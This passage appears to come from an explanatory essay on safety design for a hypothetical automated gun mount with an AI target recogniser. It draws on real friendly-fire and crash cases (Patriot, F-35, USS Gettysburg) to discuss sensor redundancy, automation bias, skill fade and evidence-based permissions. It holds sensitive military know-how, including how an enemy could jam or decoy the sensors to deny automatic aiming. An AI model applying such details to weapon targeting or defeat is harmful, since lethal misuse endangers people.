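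The F-35 has sensors that detect whether its weight is on its wheels. In one crash in Alaska, ice had partly compressed the landing gear, and all the working sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The flight computer therefore switched to its ground control rules while the aircraft was flying at more than 250 miles an hour, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Contaminated Hydraulic Fluid, Ice Led to Fiery F-35 Crash in Alaska*. The pilot lost control and ejected.

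Comparing the gear sensors with the airspeed might have exposed the contradiction, because an aircraft that has landed normally rolls much more slowly. But with that check, a faulty speed sensor that read too high after a real landing might keep the computer in its flight rules on the runway.

The gun mount has a similar weakness. Fire control, the command limiter and the monitor all use the same sensor to measure the barrel's angle. Suppose the sensor slips and reads 4 degrees too low. At top speed, the monitor brakes the barrel when the sensor reads 57.9 degrees, but the barrel is already at 61.9 degrees and stops at 63.4, past the 60-degree limit of the permitted arc. The cam switch doesn't use the sensor, so it still prevents firing over the driver's hatch, but it does not stop the barrel from hitting someone.

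The remedy is an *independent sensor*, preferably one that works differently, so that the same mud or ice is less likely to affect both. The host could stop the barrel whenever the two readings differ by more than a degree. If each sensor fails once in 10,000 hours, the mount will stop for a sensor fault about once in 5,000 hours, twice as often as with one sensor. Two readings don't show which sensor is wrong, so the host can't continue with the good one. A third sensor could help identify the faulty one, but it adds cost and maintenance.

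An enemy can also mislead a sensor that works perfectly. An inflatable tank may fool the recogniser, but a thermal camera could reveal that it has no warm engine. The enemy could put a heater inside, but each decoy would then cost more and need fuel.

### Correct modules that interact badly

Two systems can each work properly and still cause harm together. Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery* reports that a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 on 24 March 2003. The pilot believed the battery was an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. The radar and the missile both worked, but the two systems were not connected well enough to prevent the attack.

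Connecting systems can create other problems. *Navy Interoperability*, from the US research organisation CNA, describes a hypothetical case in which a destroyer, a radar aircraft and a fighter share data about an approaching jet. Their displays differ on its position, path or identity, and one shows it as two aircraft, but none of the crews knows that the displays differ. CNA calls the problem very common.

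Suppose the gun mount's mission planner can steer the vehicle, and one of its rules is to take cover when the recogniser reports an enemy. Once the vehicle is behind a building, the camera can no longer see the enemy, so the recogniser correctly reports nothing. The planner then steers the vehicle back to its route and into the enemy's view, and the recogniser reports the enemy again. If a full cycle takes 30 seconds, the vehicle is exposed in the same place twice a minute.

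Both modules may have passed every test when tested separately. Engineers could test them together, but the number of combinations grows quickly as modules are added. Three modules form three pairs, while ten form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Updating one of the ten affects nine pairs. Robust partitioning lets engineers skip joint tests for crashes and timing, but not for behaviour like this.

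The hazard analysis that Bowers and Thomas used on the XQ-58A drone takes less work than testing every combination. In their landing example, the drone aborts a landing, the operator requests another, and the drone aborts again, using up more fuel. Analysts can find such cycles on paper. Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed study, with operators, testers and system experts present if possible. The method still depends on those people to think of the harmful interactions.

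### Operators who approve by habit

The commander who asked for Hawley's study of the Patriot losses was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley traced much of that trust to decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. They had assumed crews would compensate for the computer's classification errors, but nobody had tested whether crews could. Training consisted largely of routine drills, which rewarded crews for following procedure instead of questioning what they saw.

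Better software and extra training did not solve the problem quickly. During a 2006 test of a major Patriot upgrade, Hawley's team found that crews were completing their training events without reaching the required level of performance. Attacks on friendly aircraft, and conditions that could lead to them, were still too frequent in the test.

When errors are rare, operators easily get into the habit of approving labels without checking them. Suppose the gun mount's recogniser wrongly labels one vehicle in 1,000 and an operator reviews 20 vehicles a day. The operator sees a wrong label about once every 50 days, after approving roughly 1,000 correct ones. The host can require the operator's consent, but it can't detect whether the operator checked the label or pressed the trigger out of habit.

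Trainers could insert known mistakes into simulated missions and count how many the operator rejects. If one label in 20 is wrong, a session with 200 vehicles tests the operator's judgement ten times. After the Patriot losses, the Defense Science Board similarly called for confusing scenarios with surprises.

Such training takes simulator time and may make crews slower to fire. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot but accepted that heavy missile attacks would need largely automatic operation. If the operator of a defensive gun questions every label during such an attack, a missile may get through.

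### Losing a function the crew depends on

Isolation allows the host to remove a faulty recogniser without stopping the gun, but the crew then has to find targets without it, and skills fade when people don't use them. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said in a briefing that Patriot officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

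A partial failure can be more dangerous than a complete one because the crew may not notice it. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both of its crew members ejected safely. The ship's second missile narrowly missed another F/A-18. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the ship's data link with other forces had failed for about three hours that evening and that its IFF system had a history of faults. Investigators wrote that the ship's crew acted on an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. The crew also thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

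Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025) describes several faults that could leave a display looking usable, including out-of-date IFF data and IFF replies that the ship's systems failed to match with tracks from a shared network. The crew on duty did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

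The Navy's official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasises people more than equipment. It blames too little training with the rest of the group, a crew that did not challenge mistakes firmly enough, and poor cohesion across the group. The two accounts are compatible, since crews need more practice at questioning displays when those displays are unreliable. A recogniser that crashes, restarts and loses its targets would create similar uncertainty, although neither account shows that a newer AI module would fail in the same way.

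The gun mount's host should therefore show the crew exactly what has stopped working, and trainers should regularly turn the recogniser off. If one session in four takes place without it, the crew keeps some skill at aiming by hand but loses a quarter of its practice with the recogniser. The army also has to keep manual sights and controls on the vehicle. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy reported spending over $55 million on correcting the ships' combat system and starting 15 training initiatives.

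### Permissions that shrink when evidence gets worse

A recogniser can keep running after smoke, jamming or false signals have made its answers unreliable. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes that a weapon should lose permissions immediately when the evidence behind them degrades, and regain them only after the evidence has recovered and stayed reliable for a time.

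Suppose the gun mount lets the recogniser's aim points move the barrel only while three conditions hold: the image is clear, the laser rangefinder and the camera give roughly the same distance to the target, and reports of friendly positions are no more than two seconds old. If any condition fails, the host immediately limits the recogniser to marking vehicles on the screen, and the operator has to turn the barrel. The recogniser can move the barrel again once all three conditions have held for ten seconds and the operator has given a new approval.

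Like the hysteresis in the gun mount's monitor, the delay stops permission from switching rapidly on and off, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". If permission returned after one clean frame, an enemy could deliberately cause this by briefly pausing its jamming to let the gun act on a false target. The proposal also ties each permission to the evidence behind it, so if the recogniser starts following another vehicle or switches to a new version, the old permission lapses.

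An enemy could jam the sensors continuously to stop the weapon from working. Oktenli argues that keeping full permissions would not defeat the jamming, because the weapon would then act on bad evidence. He recommends planning a reduced mode in advance, in which a weapon might still navigate, follow a target or return to a safe area.

That reply is sound, but the rule makes it easier for an enemy to deny the use of automatic aiming. An enemy who jams the gun mount for one second in every ten leaves only nine seconds of good evidence at a time, so the recogniser never regains its permission and automatic aiming stays off. A recovery period of two seconds would restore automatic aiming for about 70% of the time, if the operator approved at once, but would also give the enemy more chances to manipulate the gun. Oktenli accepts that different weapons need different recovery rules. A defensive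 gun would probably need a shorter delay than a drone hunting near civilians.

The rule might have saved the Tornado. The Patriot battery lacked some of its IFF codes and had no direct link to headquarters, so the rule would have barred it from firing on the computer's label alone. If a real anti-radiation missile had been coming, however, the crew could have died while seeking confirmation. The rule would probably not have saved the F/A-18, because three agreeing reports looked like good evidence.

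No published test results support the proposal. The Modern War Institute article suggests that testers record a weapon's permissions throughout a simulated electronic attack, to see whether it loses them on time and whether it regains them too soon. Pentagon rules already call for tests under electronic attack but, according to the article, do not make this record a standard measurement.

### Does isolation create false confidence?

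Isolation may lead people to trust a module more than they should. An official who hears that a mathematically proven kernel confines the recogniser may assume that the recogniser is also proven safe. The army might then shorten its recognition tests or let the recogniser fire without consent. Patriot's history makes this plausible, because Hawley found that its apparent success against Scuds in 1991 encouraged users to trust it without question.

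But the crews of the Patriots and the Gettysburg trusted their systems too much even though nobody had told them that strong isolation made those systems safe. Removing the barriers from the gun mount would let crashes spread without making its operator more careful or its recogniser more accurate. The evidence supports a warning about trust in automation generally, and gives little reason to think that isolation makes overtrust worse.

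The danger is greatest when someone uses evidence about containment to justify giving a module more authority. The approval papers for the gun mount could guard against this by stating together that isolation contains 99.9% of the recogniser's crashes and that the recogniser fails to find the right vehicle in 10% of missions. Only better recognition, or better checks on its output, would justify letting the recogniser choose what to shoot.
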